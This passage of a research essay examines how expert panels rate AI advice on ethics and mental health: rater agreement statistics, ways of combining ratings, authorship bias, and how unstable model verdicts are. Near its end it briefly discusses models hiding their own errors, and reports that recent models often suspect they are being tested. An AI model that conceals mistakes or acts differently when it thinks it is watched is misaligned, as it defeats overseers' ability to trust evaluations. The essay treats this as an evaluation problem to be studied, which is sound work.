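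Researchers also shouldn't assume that the minority has made a mistake. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two large collections of pairwise comparisons of chatbot responses. People preferred different responses for 39% of the pairs in the first collection and 24% in the second. In the samples that the researchers checked by hand, response length contributed to 38% and 44% of the disagreements, and errors in the responses contributed to only 14% and 24%. Those people were judging responses to everyday requests, so the mix of causes may differ for ethical advice.

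*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) distinguishes disagreements that researchers should settle from those they should keep. If two clinicians disagree about whether an AI-written medical note preserves an emergency instruction, one of them is wrong. But they can have good reasons to disagree about whether the note is complete enough, and researchers should record both views. In the nurse's case, researchers should settle any disagreement about the hospital's reporting deadline, but keep the different views on how much a colleague deserves a chance to own up.

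### Three psychiatrists and 360 responses

Jafari and colleagues combined ratings with interviews to find out why experts disagree about AI advice on mental health. They wrote 90 messages from imaginary users, varying how serious the problem was and how openly the user described it. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2, all since replaced, responded to every message.

Three psychiatrists rated the 360 responses on eight qualities, without knowing which model had written them. Each quality had a five-point scale with a description of every point, and 5 was always the best score. Beforehand, the psychiatrists spent 90 minutes together going over the scales, rating practice examples and discussing their differences. Afterwards, each gave an interview of 45 to 60 minutes.

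The table shows the intraclass correlation (ICC) for a single rater, and each psychiatrist's average score.

| Quality | ICC | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm (5 = none) | 0.161 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm (5 = none) | 0.186 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
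| Empathy | 0.204 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Practical next steps | 0.274 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

All eight figures are poor by the usual standards. Averaging the three psychiatrists' ratings raised the ICC to between 0.223 and 0.556, which is still no better than fair.

Jafari and colleagues emphasise that the three psychiatrists disagreed most about the most dangerous topics. Their ratings were on average 0.60 points from the mean of the three for responses about suicidal thoughts and hallucinations, and 0.46 points from it for responses about attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The difference between suicide and ADHD is probably real, but it is small. For comparison, the average distance is 0.44 for ratings of 4, 4 and 5, and 0.67 for ratings of 3, 4 and 5.

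The raters disagreed most about boundaries, meaning how clearly a response states an AI system's limits and advises professional help. Rater C gave 332 of the 360 responses (92%) a 2, while Rater A gave a mix of 3s, 4s and 5s.

In the interviews, the psychiatrists described three different outlooks:

- Rater A put safety first. A response that avoided direct harm generally passed, even if it did little to help.
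- Rater B cared most about whether the user would go on to seek help. A safe response could still fail if it was so cold that the user closed the chat.
- Rater C stressed culture and circumstances. Since a model can't know who the user is or what help they have, C wanted it to say explicitly that it was an AI and not a professional.

### Is the disagreement principled?

Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists disagreed on principle and that more training or discussion wouldn't have resolved the disagreement. The best evidence is that psychiatrist C's ratings on boundaries match the standard C described. C also gave the lowest average scores of the three for boundaries and empathy but the highest on both harm scales, so C wasn't simply a harsh marker.

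(Jafari and colleagues interpret those high harm scores as a sign that C saw the most danger in the responses. But on their printed scales a 5 means no harm, so C saw the least.)

However, the boundaries scale may have caused much of the split. A response gets a 2 if it has no disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans. It gets a 4 if it states its role clearly and recommends professional care when needed. A response that recommends a doctor, diagnoses nothing and never mentions being an AI fits neither description. Experts will give it a 2 if they look for the disclaimer and a 4 if they look for the referral. Expert A gave 170 responses a 4, and Expert C gave 163 of those a 2.

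Two separate questions would have avoided this problem, one about what each response contained and one about what it should contain. A and C might well have agreed about which responses contained a disclaimer and which recommended seeing a doctor. They would still have disagreed about whether a disclaimer is necessary, which does seem to be a difference in values.

Differences in strictness between experts also lower the coefficients, and can make Krippendorff's alpha negative even when the experts put the responses in the same order. Suppose one expert gives half of a large set of responses a 5 and the other half a 4, and a colleague rates every response exactly two points lower. The squared gap between their ratings of a response is always 4, compared with an average of 2.5 across all possible pairs of ratings, so alpha is 1 − 4/2.5 = −0.6. The alpha of −0.203 for boundaries therefore doesn't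 necessarily mean, as Jafari and colleagues take it to, that when one psychiatrist scored a response high, the others scored it low.

The ICC in the table also counts differences in the experts' strictness as disagreement. A rough calculation from the published scores suggests that removing those differences would raise the ICC for boundaries from 0.087 to between 0.2 and 0.3. That would still be poor agreement, so strictness explains only part of the disagreement.

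The bunched scores also help explain the low ICC, since bunching can lower it just as it lowers kappa. All but two of the averages in the table lie between 3.5 and 4.8, and C gave nearly every response the same score for boundaries.

The study also had only one psychiatrist for each outlook. A, B and C differed in specialty and experience too, and a second safety-first psychiatrist might have rated the responses quite differently from A. To show that outlooks cause the disagreement, researchers would need to identify experts' outlooks before the rating began and include several experts with each outlook. Each psychiatrist rated each response only once, so nobody knows how many of the differences were careless mistakes.

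Clinicians agreed much more closely about suicide when they used the concrete VERA-MH criteria, with an alpha of 0.77. Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, report that the three clinicians who rated each conversation were unanimous on 336 of 450 verdicts. The clinicians all worked for Spring Health, which developed VERA-MH, and this may have helped them agree.

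But VERA-MH had already settled the question that divided A and C. Under its criteria, a chatbot that never reminds the user that it is an AI can't get the top rating for boundaries, and the clinicians had to apply that rule whether or not they agreed with it. Even so, when two clinicians disagreed, the most common combination of ratings was "best practice" and "high potential for harm".

The psychiatrists therefore seem to disagree about disclaimers on principle. For the other seven qualities, we can't tell from the study how much of the disagreement came from principle and how much from differences in strictness, mistakes or a narrow range of responses.

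### Nine ratings, four results

Researchers often need a result even when they can't establish why experts disagree. Suppose nine experts give Response B ratings of 2, 3, 3, 5, 7, 7, 8, 8 and 9, as in the earlier example, and a result of 7 or more counts as appropriate. Suppose also that the four lowest ratings came from ward managers and the other five from staff nurses.

| Method | Calculation | Result |
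|---|---|---|
| Average | 52/9 = 5.8 | Not appropriate |
| Majority vote | 5 of 9 gave at least 7 | Appropriate |
| Majority vote, with seats for eight managers and four nurses | 4 of 12 would give at least 7 | Not appropriate |
| Dropping contested responses | Three ratings from 1 to 3, five from 7 to 9 | No verdict |

This choice alone could determine whether a model that often gives advice like Response B passes or fails a study. Researchers who choose the method after seeing the ratings can pick the result they want.

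Averaging uses every rating, including how strongly each expert approves or disapproves, and random errors tend to cancel out. But it hides disagreement between groups. The managers' average is 3.3 and the nurses' is 7.8, so the overall average of 5.8 describes neither group. Jafari and colleagues make the same objection to averaging the ratings of a psychiatrist who puts safety first with those of one who focuses on culture, because the result is a compromise that neither chose.

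A majority vote is easy to explain, and one extreme rating can't distort it. But it gives the same verdict for a 5–4 vote as for a 9–0 vote. If one nurse had given Response B a 6 instead of a 7, the verdict would have changed.

Disagreement matters for training as well as testing. Developers often use majority verdicts to train a reward model, which predicts how much people will like a response. Zhang and colleagues found that reward models trained this way predict about as clear a preference between two responses when people disagreed about them as when people agreed. An AI system trained with these scores can learn to give everyone the answer that one side prefers.

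### Five physicians as an answer key

In a study of patient autonomy at the Mayo Clinic in 2025, Mugu and colleagues treated the majority vote of five physicians as the correct answer to each case. The lead researcher took the 44 cases from a casebook on clinical ethics and from clinical experience. In one, an ambulance crew must decide whether to take a 79-year-old man to hospital. He has chest pain and a history of heart attacks, but he refuses treatment. He is in distress but knows who and where he is.

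The physicians' kappa of 0.77 implies that they disagreed on roughly seven to 13 of the 44 cases. The researchers used the majority answer as the reference for every case, so a model that sided with two physicians against three was marked wrong, just as it would have been for contradicting all five. When the researchers reworked their prompts to reduce the mismatches, they were also pushing the models towards the majority on cases where the physicians had disagreed.

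Some of the physicians' disagreements may have come from missing facts. Two physicians with the same view of autonomy could disagree about the man who refuses to go to hospital. One who thinks pain is clouding his judgement might take him anyway, while one who thinks he understands the risk would respect his refusal. A better report would score each model separately on unanimous and divided cases, because an answer that differs from all five physicians' is much stronger evidence of a mistake than one that differs from only some of theirs.

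A panel with a nurse, a hospital lawyer or a former patient might have produced a different answer key, especially for the close votes.

### Calling in another expert

Many researchers ask an extra expert to settle disagreements, which is called adjudication. To save time, they often do this only when the ratings are far apart. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026), a paper about AI tools that tell patients how urgently they need care, counted a disagreement between clinicians as substantial if their ratings were at least three points apart on a six-point scale. In one set of evaluations, only 19 of about 520 pairs of ratings were this far apart. Twelve of the 19 concerned prudence, the user's trust or the safety of the advice, and none concerned clarity or jargon.

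Adjudication works well for factual disagreements, such as whether the hospital has a reporting deadline, because an adjudicator can look up the answer. It works less well for disagreements about values, because the result depends on whom the researchers ask. If the philosopher and the ward sister disagree about Response B, a second ward sister may well agree with the first ward sister. A threshold for adjudication also leaves smaller disagreements unresolved, even though a 2 and a 4 on a six-point scale can reflect opposite views of whether the advice is acceptable.

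The choice of method sometimes makes little difference. In Bentley and colleagues' study, a psychologist and two other clinicians judged each conversation. The psychologist was in the minority in only seven of the 113 verdicts that split two to one, so following the psychologist would have given almost the same results as following the majority.

A panel's verdict can also depend on which expert the researchers treat as correct. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* describes a test of an AI system that flagged possible problems in 124 urology consultations. Three academic urologists used the same guidelines but showed only slight to fair agreement about which flags were meaningful, so the system's measured accuracy depended on whose judgement was used as the reference.

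### Discussing and rating again

Experts can also discuss their ratings and then rate again, as in the RAND/UCLA method. For the second round, each panellist gets a sheet showing their own rating and how many people gave each rating. The moderator focuses on the cases where ratings vary widely and tries to find out whether the experts really disagree or the description is unclear.

McDonnell, Meijler and colleagues (1996), in *Panellist Consistency in the Assessment of Medical Appropriateness*, compared the two rounds of ratings by a Dutch panel of heart specialists on 1,126 kinds of case. Agreement increased and most verdicts on appropriateness stayed the same, but many cases moved from an equivocal verdict to a definite one. The panel's discussion may have cleared up misunderstandings, or it may have led doubtful experts to follow confident ones.

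The Delphi method, an older procedure, reduces the pressure on experts to follow one another. They traditionally answer questionnaires without meeting, get a summary of the group's answers, and answer again. According to *An LLM-based Delphi Study to Predict GenAI Evolution* (2025), the method's originators wanted the most reliable consensus a group of specialists could reach.

Several rounds of rating don't always produce consensus. In *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026), experts had reached consensus on 29 of 48 items after two rounds. The researchers added concrete examples for the third round, but only two more items reached consensus, and 87.8% of individual ratings didn't change. After the second round, the experts agreed on all seven items about how people learn but on none of the four about emotions. When disagreement lasts through three rounds like this, it is less likely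 to come from slips or simple misunderstandings.

Experts can also reach consensus by becoming vague. *The Human-AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (2025) warns that answers may drift towards averages or general statements and lose the conditions that experts attach to their advice. A panel on the nurse's case might agree unanimously that "the error should be reported promptly", even though "promptly" could mean within the hour to a supporter of Response A and tomorrow to a supporter of Response B. The agreed sentence would also omit a condition that both might accept, such as "he can have until tomorrow if a doctor has checked the patient".

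Jafari and colleagues worry that ratings given after long discussions measure conformity instead of professional judgement. Researchers can reduce this risk by keeping the first-round ratings and publishing both rounds. Readers can then see which experts changed their ratings, and whether the junior members all moved towards the senior members' ratings.

### Leaving out contested cases

The simplest way to remove disagreement is to drop the responses that caused it. Zhang and colleagues note that the original release of HelpSteer2, one of their two collections of comparisons, left out examples with high disagreement. They also suggest removing divisive examples from tests in which an LLM judge must pick a winner, because the judge would otherwise penalise a model for a choice that many people prefer.

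Dropping contested cases makes sense if the test needs a correct answer for every item. But in ethics, contested cases are often the ones people most want advice on. A study that dropped them might report that a model gives excellent ethical advice when it was scored mainly on uncontested cases, such as whether nurses should steal drugs. The panel's agreement would also look higher, because the disagreements were removed before it was calculated. At the very least, researchers should report how many cases they dropped and what these were about.

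### Correcting for strictness

If some experts are stricter than others, researchers can estimate how strict each one is and adjust for it. The usual tool is the many-facet Rasch model. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026), which applies it to ratings of summaries, gives this formula for the choice between a rating of c and the next one up:

log [P(c + 1) / P(c)] = θ − ρ − δ − τ_c.

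Here θ is the quality of the response, ρ is the expert's strictness, δ is how hard it is to score well on the quality being rated, and τ_c is how hard it is to get from a rating of c to c + 1. Suppose θ is 2, δ is 0 and τ_c is 0.5. An expert with a strictness of 0.5 has log-odds of 1 of giving the higher rating, and so is about 2.7 times as likely to give it as the lower one. A stricter colleague, with a strictness of 1.5, has log-odds of 0 and is equally likely to give either.

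Correcting for how strict each expert is helps most when the experts rate different responses. Without the correction, a model whose responses happened to go to strict experts would look worse than it is. Any two experts still need to have rated some of the same responses, or be linked through other experts whose responses overlap with theirs. Otherwise, researchers can't distinguish a strict expert from one who received bad responses.

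The formula gives each expert a single level of strictness, so it wouldn't fit Jafari and colleagues' Rater C, who was the strictest of the three on boundaries and the most lenient on harm. *Rating the Raters* (2026) explains that researchers in the Rasch tradition treat a poor fit like this as information about the raters, the items or the thing being measured, and don't adjust the model to remove it.

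A difference in values can also look like strictness. Suppose that every response in a study recommends giving someone time to own up, and the ward managers oppose this on principle. They will rate every response low, and the correction for strictness will remove their objection. Researchers can guard against this by including responses the managers would probably like, such as advice to report at once.

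### Reporting every rating

Researchers can avoid choosing between experts by publishing all the ratings. For Response B, they might report that five of nine experts found it appropriate, one was unsure and three found it inappropriate, and that all five supporters were staff nurses. According to *AcuityBench* (2026), which tests how well models judge the urgency of medical problems, researchers increasingly argue for this approach because disagreement can reflect real uncertainty or several defensible judgements.

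Researchers can also use the spread of expert opinion to score an LLM judge. For example, 56% of experts approved of Response B. Suppose one judge had predicted 95% and another 60%. Both would have been right that a majority approved, but the second would have been much closer to the actual share.

The main weakness is that a small panel gives only a rough estimate of expert opinion. With nine experts, the standard error of that 56% is about 17 percentage points. Publishing every rating also keeps rating mistakes, which readers may take for minority opinions. A short reason next to each rating would help readers tell the difference.

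### Choosing a jury

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) presents a way to choose whose opinions count. The researchers applied it to online comments, where people often disagree about what is toxic. Most systems that detect toxic comments learn to predict the majority's verdict. Gordon and colleagues instead trained a system to predict how each person in the data would rate a new comment.

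The user then chooses the makeup of a 12-person jury, for example six women and six men. The system picks matching people from the data, predicts their ratings and averages them. It repeats this with 100 different juries and reports the median result. It also shows how each juror would probably have voted.

The researchers asked 18 moderators of online communities to choose juries, and analysed the choices of 16. The share of non-white members on these juries was 2.9 times the share among the people who had originally rated the comments. The juries changed about 14% of a standard system's verdicts, mostly on divisive comments. Two random raters disagreed 46.4% of the time about the comments whose verdicts changed, compared with 37.2% for the others. The new system predicted individual jurors' ratings more accurately, with an average error of 0.62 points instead of 1.05.

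For ethical advice, a hospital could use this approach to predict how a jury of nurses and patients would judge a response, and compare that with the predicted judgment of a jury of doctors. The approach makes the choice of experts explicit, whereas the result of a majority vote depends on who happened to join the panel. However, it needs many ratings from many people. Nine experts who rate 40 responses each provide only 360 ratings, probably far too few to predict how any of them would judge a new dilemma.

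The predictions can also be unfair to the people they represent. Xu and Jurgens warn that when a system has little data on a group, its predictions may reflect stereotypes. Knowing that someone is a ward manager, for example, isn't enough to predict what she thinks about second chances. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a user could deliberately leave out a group whose views are inconvenient. They recommend disclosing who is on the jury to everyone affected.

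A small panel can use a simpler version without predictions. For example, giving the ward managers and the staff nurses equal weight lowers the average for Response B from 5.8 to 5.5. Researchers could publish both figures to show how much the result depends on the mix of experts.

### Whether a panel needs one verdict

The case for consensus is that someone has to decide. A nurse will either report her colleague or not, and a hospital has to allow its staff to use a model or forbid it. If the experts only publish their disagreement, they leave the decision to someone who probably knows less, or who has a commercial interest in the answer. Some disagreements also come from mistakes, such as an expert believing in a deadline that doesn't exist, and there is little reason to preserve those.

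The case against settling on a single verdict is that it can make the experts look more certain than they are. It can also hide the views of the people bad advice would harm, if they are a minority on the panel. Jafari and colleagues add that adjudication assumes there is a correct answer for discussion to reveal. Their Rater B said, "There's no blood test for a good response."

That last argument is weaker than it seems, because courts and ethics committees often have to decide divided cases and can do so by majority without claiming that the minority made an error. They need a rule that everyone knew beforehand and a record of the dissent. Researchers running a panel study can meet both requirements by fixing a decision rule before they collect the data and publishing every rating.

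The best rule depends on how much harm a mistake could do. A bare majority may be enough to choose between two safe responses, but when advice could hurt someone, it makes more sense to let a minority block it. Jafari and colleagues recommend treating strong disagreement as a signal for more cautious behaviour or human review. If three ratings of 3 or below were enough to trigger a review, Response B would get one, even though most of the panel approved of it.

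The reviewers could then ask the ward managers what they object to. If the managers are worried about an exhausted nurse giving out drugs tonight, a version of Response B that advises him not to do so until he has reported the error might satisfy both groups. If the managers think a nurse should never wait to report an error, changing the response won't help, and the hospital will have to choose between the two groups' views.

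## What a panel's verdict shows about a model

When nine experts approve of a response, they approve of one text that a model wrote once, for one version of one scenario. A hospital that wants to let its staff use the model also needs to know whether the experts were judging the ethics or the prose, and whether the model would do as well on a different case next month.

### Forty-three clinicians guess the author

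A panel can favor a response because of its length, fluency or kind tone. The clinicians in Elhassan and colleagues' study, for example, seem to have chosen between medical answers partly by length and clarity. Experts may also react to who they think wrote a response.

Franke Föyen, Zapel and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, studied this with 43 licensed mental health clinicians in Sweden. They took six readers' letters from a newspaper advice column and the replies by the newspaper's mental health experts. GPT-4, since replaced, wrote a second reply to each letter, with 20 other columns to draw on, and the researchers removed signs of AI writing such as bullet points. The clinicians judged 104 pairs of replies without being told who wrote them. They scored each reply from 1 to 5 on four qualities and guessed whether an AI or an expert had written it.

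The clinicians guessed the author correctly 45% of the time, no better than chance. The table shows the average scores, first by the true author and then by the author the clinicians guessed.

| Quality | AI wrote it | Expert wrote it | Believed AI | Believed expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific quality | 3.46 | 3.21 | 2.93 | 3.75 |
| Shares the reader's feelings | 3.45 | 3.05 | 2.42 | 4.12 |
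| Understands the reader's feelings | 3.67 | 3.39 | 2.91 | 4.19 |
| Wants to help | 3.66 | 3.27 | 2.83 | 4.13 |

The AI's replies scored higher than the experts' on every quality, but only the differences in sharing feelings and wanting to help were larger than chance would explain. Replies scored higher when raters believed an expert had written them than when they believed the AI had, and these differences were three to five times as large as those between the actual authors.

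Franke Föyen and colleagues conclude that clinicians are biased towards advice they attribute to an expert. That may be right, but the scores can't rule out that clinicians assumed a psychologist had written a reply because they found it warm and sensible.

The researchers also report that the clinicians preferred the AI's advice overall, but this finding is less certain. Their estimate corresponds to odds of about 1,000 to 1, and an effect that large usually means a statistical model has too little data. They had calculated that they needed more than 95 clinicians for a yes-or-no question like this one, but stopped at 43 because time and money ran out. One columnist also wrote roughly two thirds of the expert replies in the test, so the result partly reflects what the clinicians thought of that columnist's advice.

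### Showing people the author's name

Researchers have to control what people believe about the author to find out whether that belief changes their judgement. Meincke and colleagues did this in a larger experiment after their pilot with GPT-4 and the Ethicist column. They randomly divided 642 lay people into three groups and gave each person five of 20 dilemmas from the column.

One group saw no advice and said whether they would rather hear from a human expert or an AI such as ChatGPT. They chose the human 72.6% of the time. Another group read both pieces of advice with their true authors named, and found the human's more useful 53.2% of the time. The third group read the same advice without the authors' names and chose the human's 46.3% of the time.

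The fall from 72.6% to 53.2% suggests that reading GPT-4's advice won people over, though Meincke and colleagues acknowledge that a change in the question may explain some of the fall. The question changed from which adviser people would prefer to which advice was more useful, and someone can find ChatGPT's advice useful but still want to talk to a person.

The comparison between the two groups that read the advice is much cleaner, because only the names differed. Showing them cost GPT-4 about 7 percentage points. (Meincke and colleagues call the 46.3% a remaining "algorithm aversion", which is an odd description, since nobody in that group knew which advice came from the algorithm.)

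The ratings moved in the same direction. With the names shown, Appiah's advice scored 0.28 points higher than GPT-4's on a seven-point scale. With them hidden, it scored 0.11 points lower, a difference that could be due to chance. The names therefore shifted the result by 0.39 points, which is small next to the Swedish clinicians' gap of 1.70 points on a five-point scale. Lay people and clinicians may react differently to AI, but the contrast suggests that many of the clinicians decided a reply was good and then assumed an expert had written it.

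The content of the advice also mattered. For four of the dilemmas, including one about moving unattended beach gear, GPT-4 was less popular with people who had read its advice than with people who had read only the dilemma. In these cases, GPT-4's advice was more abstract than Appiah's, which said plainly what to do.

### A moral Turing test

In a Turing test, judges try to tell a machine's answers from a person's. Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) ran one in *A moral Turing test*, with lay judges and two versions of GPT-3.5. Both models were already old when the researchers collected their data in 2024. Thirty people and the two models answered 60 scenarios with a yes or no and a reason. The scenarios ranged from when to buy a computer to whether to push someone off a footbridge to save five others. Another 153 people then read about 45 answers each. They guessed who had written each one,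 earning a small bonus for every correct guess, and said whether they agreed with the answer and the reason.

The judges correctly distinguished the model's answers from people's 64% of the time for the older version, text-davinci-002, and 71% of the time for its successor, text-davinci-003. They tended to attribute short answers, answers with typos and answers that used "I" to people. They also noticed that the models often repeated the question's wording ("it is not appropriate to...").

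For the hardest personal dilemmas, such as the footbridge, the judges agreed more with the models' answers than with people's, though the difference was clear only for text-davinci-003. But they generally agreed less with answers they believed an AI had written. Garcia and colleagues suggest that people favour their own group, humans.

Here too, the judges may have formed an opinion of the answer first and then guessed who wrote it. In a further set of answers, which the researchers had edited to sound more human, judges took words about costs and benefits, such as "save" and "sacrificing", as a sign of AI, although the models were no more inclined than people to sacrifice one person for several. A judge who dislikes reasoning about costs and benefits, and expects it from machines, will attribute the answers she rejects to an AI even if their authorship had no effect on her opinion.

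### Rewriting responses and checking the blinding

The obvious remedy is to put every response into the same style. Garcia and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rewrite text-davinci-002's answers to make them shorter and simpler, with a few typos. Judges then found the answers harder to recognize as AI-written. For the personal dilemmas, their accuracy fell below 60%, but was still better than chance.

The judges also no longer preferred the AI's answers to those dilemmas. This is weak evidence that they had preferred its style, because they had never clearly preferred text-davinci-002's answers. GPT-3.5 was also told to keep each answer within 120 characters and avoid abstract concepts, so its rewriting may have removed some of the reasons as well as the style.

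The same thing could happen to the advice given to the nurse. One response might tell her to give her colleague a day to report the error, have the patient checked tonight, and make sure he gives out no more drugs until he does. Cut to 120 characters, it might read, "Give him a day to report it himself. Nobody got hurt and he deserves the chance," which an expert would be right to mark down.

A safer method is to have one editor rewrite the human and AI responses to a similar length, keeping every recommendation and reason, and have someone else list the recommendations before and after editing to check that they match. Meincke and colleagues avoided editing by giving GPT-4 a sample of Appiah's writing to imitate, but users who don't ask for that style will get something different. Researchers who want to know how people will react to a product as it is should also test the original responses.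 The difference between the two results would show how much the presentation contributed.

Researchers can also ask the experts to guess who wrote each answer, preferably after they have finished all the ratings. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, had 299 US adults rate the quality of moral judgements before guessing which ones came from GPT-4. Garcia and colleagues asked about both agreement and authorship for every answer, which probably kept the judges thinking about authorship.

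The guesses allow a rough estimate of how much the blinding failed. Let a be the share of guesses that are right, and g the number of points an expert adds when she believes a person wrote the response. If the panel reads equal numbers of human and AI responses, the human ones gain an unfair advantage of

(2a − 1) × g.

If experts guess at chance, a is 0.5 and the advantage is zero. If they are right 71% of the time, and we use the 0.39 points from the Ethicist experiment as a rough value for g, the human responses would gain 0.42 × 0.39 = 0.16 points.

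If judges guess the author wrongly more often than correctly, the AI gains instead. The Swedish clinicians were right 45% of the time, so they must have attributed the AI's replies to experts 10 percentage points more often than they did the experts' own replies. If their belief about the author had caused the whole 1.70-point gap for sharing feelings, this would have given the AI 0.17 points, nearly half of its 0.40-point lead.

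### Another model or another run

Even if experts judge only the ethics, their verdict covers only one model on one occasion. In an October 2026 audit of medical ethics recommendations, Mitsuyama and colleagues looked at how much answers vary between models and between runs. They put 60 dilemmas to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-3-8B, all since replaced, and asked each model every question three times.

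Two models gave the same yes-or-no answer 79% of the time (kappa 0.55). All five models answered 59 of the dilemmas, and they disagreed on 27 of these. In 13 of the 27, only Llama-3-8B, which is much smaller than the full-size DeepSeek-R1, differed from the rest. The other four models therefore agreed on 45 of the 59. So a panel's verdict on one leading model's yes-or-no answers is a reasonable first guess at its verdict on another's.

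A panel's verdict is a poorer guide to models' reasoning than to their answers. Mitsuyama and colleagues compared the models' reasons in seven dilemmas where all five models answered no, and found materially different justifications in two. An expert who approved of one model's justification for answering no might well object to another's.

Agreement also seemed to depend on the topic. Kappa was 0.84 for public health and 0.18 for research ethics, but these figures are very rough because they are based on just ten and nine dilemmas, respectively.

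Repeating the question made less difference. DeepSeek-R1 gave the same answer all three times on 85% of the dilemmas, and Claude and Llama did so on every dilemma they answered, but the researchers had set the models to be as predictable as possible. Consistency also isn't a sign of good judgement, since Llama was consistent but was most often the only model to disagree with the others.

The dilemmas had a median length of 18 words. Real requests for advice are longer and messier, and people describe the same situation in different ways.

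### The same quarrel, told differently

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (March 2026) that rewording a quarrel can change a model's verdict far more often than repeating the same prompt does. They took 2,939 quarrels from the forum r/AmITheAsshole and had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite each one in 11 ways meant to preserve the moral conflict. Two reviewers checked 100 of the new versions and agreed that all of them preserved it.

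GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B then decided whether the narrator, the other person, everyone or no one was at fault. They could also ask for more information. All four models have since been replaced. In a separate test, the researchers changed the instructions instead of the story.

| What changed | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| A trivial detail or sentence | 7.5% |
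| A remark that makes one side look better or worse | 10.8% |
| The story's point of view | 24.3% |
| The place of the instructions in the prompt | 22.5% |
| The order (explanation before verdict) | 22.8% |
| The format (free advice instead of set verdicts) | 55.0% |

Even trivial edits probably caused some verdicts to change. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva regard the 7.5% rate of changed verdicts after such edits as noise, because the models gave inconsistent verdicts on 8.3% of quarrels without any edits. But the 8.3% counts any disagreement among three runs. A single new run would differ from the majority less often, by a rough calculation on 3% to 6% of quarrels.

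The effect of point of view may be somewhat overstated. The retellings also removed the forum's jargon, and the researchers describe prompts tailored to each format, so part of the 24.3% may come from different instructions.

A changed verdict isn't always a mistake, either. In one quarrel, a man's girlfriend asked for Earl Grey tea. He asked whether she was sure, because caffeine makes her anxious, and she felt judged. Three of the four models said nobody was at fault. When the story ended with him saying he didn't think he had done anything wrong, instead of asking whether he had, three of the four blamed him. The events were the same, but a reader could fairly take his confidence as a hint about how he had spoken to her.

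The answer format matters most for panels. The models blamed the narrator alone in 38.2% of cases when they had to pick a verdict, but in only 9.2% when they could answer freely. Their free answers often gave support and practical advice without blaming anyone. Some of this difference comes from sorting the free answers into verdicts, since two people who sorted a sample agreed on only 66% of them. Even so, a multiple-choice test could make a model look much sterner than it seems to its users. Panels that read free answers avoid this problem.

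Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested no human advisers, so their figures don't show that models are less consistent than people. Wording also had a large effect on the philosophers in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiment.

The models' verdicts were least stable when they found no one at fault. Changes to the story overturned 54.0% of these verdicts, compared with 8.9% of those that found the other person at fault. A panel's approval is therefore a weaker guide to a model's future answers in balanced dilemmas like the nurse's, where decent people could act either way.

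### How many responses a panel needs to see

One response per scenario may not be enough if a model's advice varies. If a model gives the nurse sound advice four times out of five and otherwise tells her to keep quiet, a panel that reads one response has an 80% chance of missing the bad advice. With five responses the chance is 33% (0.8⁵), and with ten it is 11%.

Rare failures are harder to find. Zhu and Lazar write that early research on models' moral reasoning reflected an astonishing leap from almost nothing to near perfection, and that more recent work looks for the "missing 9s", as in the step from 90% to 99.9%. If one response in a hundred is dangerous, a panel that reads 60 responses has a 55% chance of seeing no dangerous ones.

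A panel can judge a sample of a model's responses. Researchers can collect ten responses to each of several wordings of the question, have an assistant or an LLM judge sort them by what they tell the nurse to do, and show the panel one or two of each kind. They can then weight the panel's ratings by how often each kind occurs.

### New versions and long conversations

A company can replace a model before a panel's results are published, and even successive versions can differ, as Garcia and colleagues found with two versions of GPT-3.5. In the personal dilemmas, text-davinci-003 was less willing than people to sacrifice someone for the greater good. Judges clearly preferred its answers to people's, but they did not clearly prefer text-davinci-002's. Nobody could have predicted either result from a panel's ratings of the older version alone.

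Researchers can avoid repeating much of the earlier work by keeping the scenarios and ratings. When a new version of the model comes out, they can run the same scenarios and send experts the responses whose recommendations differ from the old version's, plus a sample of the rest in case the reasons have changed.

Conversations cause a different problem because real users argue back. If a model advises the nurse to report the error at once, she might reply that her colleague has three children and will lose his job. If the model then agrees that the report can wait, without mentioning the patient, its excellent first response hasn't helped her. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell and colleagues surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that tested models' ethical competence. Sixty-six used fixed test cases, and only two used situations that changed in response to what the model did.

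Wang and colleagues had simulated users put this kind of pressure on models that offered mental health support, and a panel study could do the same with ethical advice. Researchers would write a few objections for each scenario, raise the same ones with every model, and ask the experts to judge the whole transcript.

### Good advice and good conduct

A person can give excellent advice about honesty and still lie. Snoswell and colleagues distinguish the ability to understand moral concepts from the ability to act on that understanding. In their view, models are far better at understanding moral concepts than at acting on them, and success at understanding doesn't predict success at acting.

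For example, a hospital might use a model both to advise staff and to keep its drug records. The model tells a nurse to report errors promptly. One night it enters a wrong dose itself, and it could correct the entry without telling anyone. The panel's high rating for its advice is very little evidence about whether it will report the error.

Researchers can test conduct directly by giving a model a task with an opportunity to cheat or hide a mistake. These tests have their own weakness, because recent models often suspect they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered this possibility in 96% of cases.

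Snoswell and colleagues see an opportunity in the gap between what a model understands about ethics and how it behaves. Recognising a good answer is usually easier than producing one. If a model can learn to recognise good moral reasoning, developers can use it to score other models during training to improve their behaviour. Expert panels could supply examples of good reasoning, although the models would then learn the panel's mistakes too.

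### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

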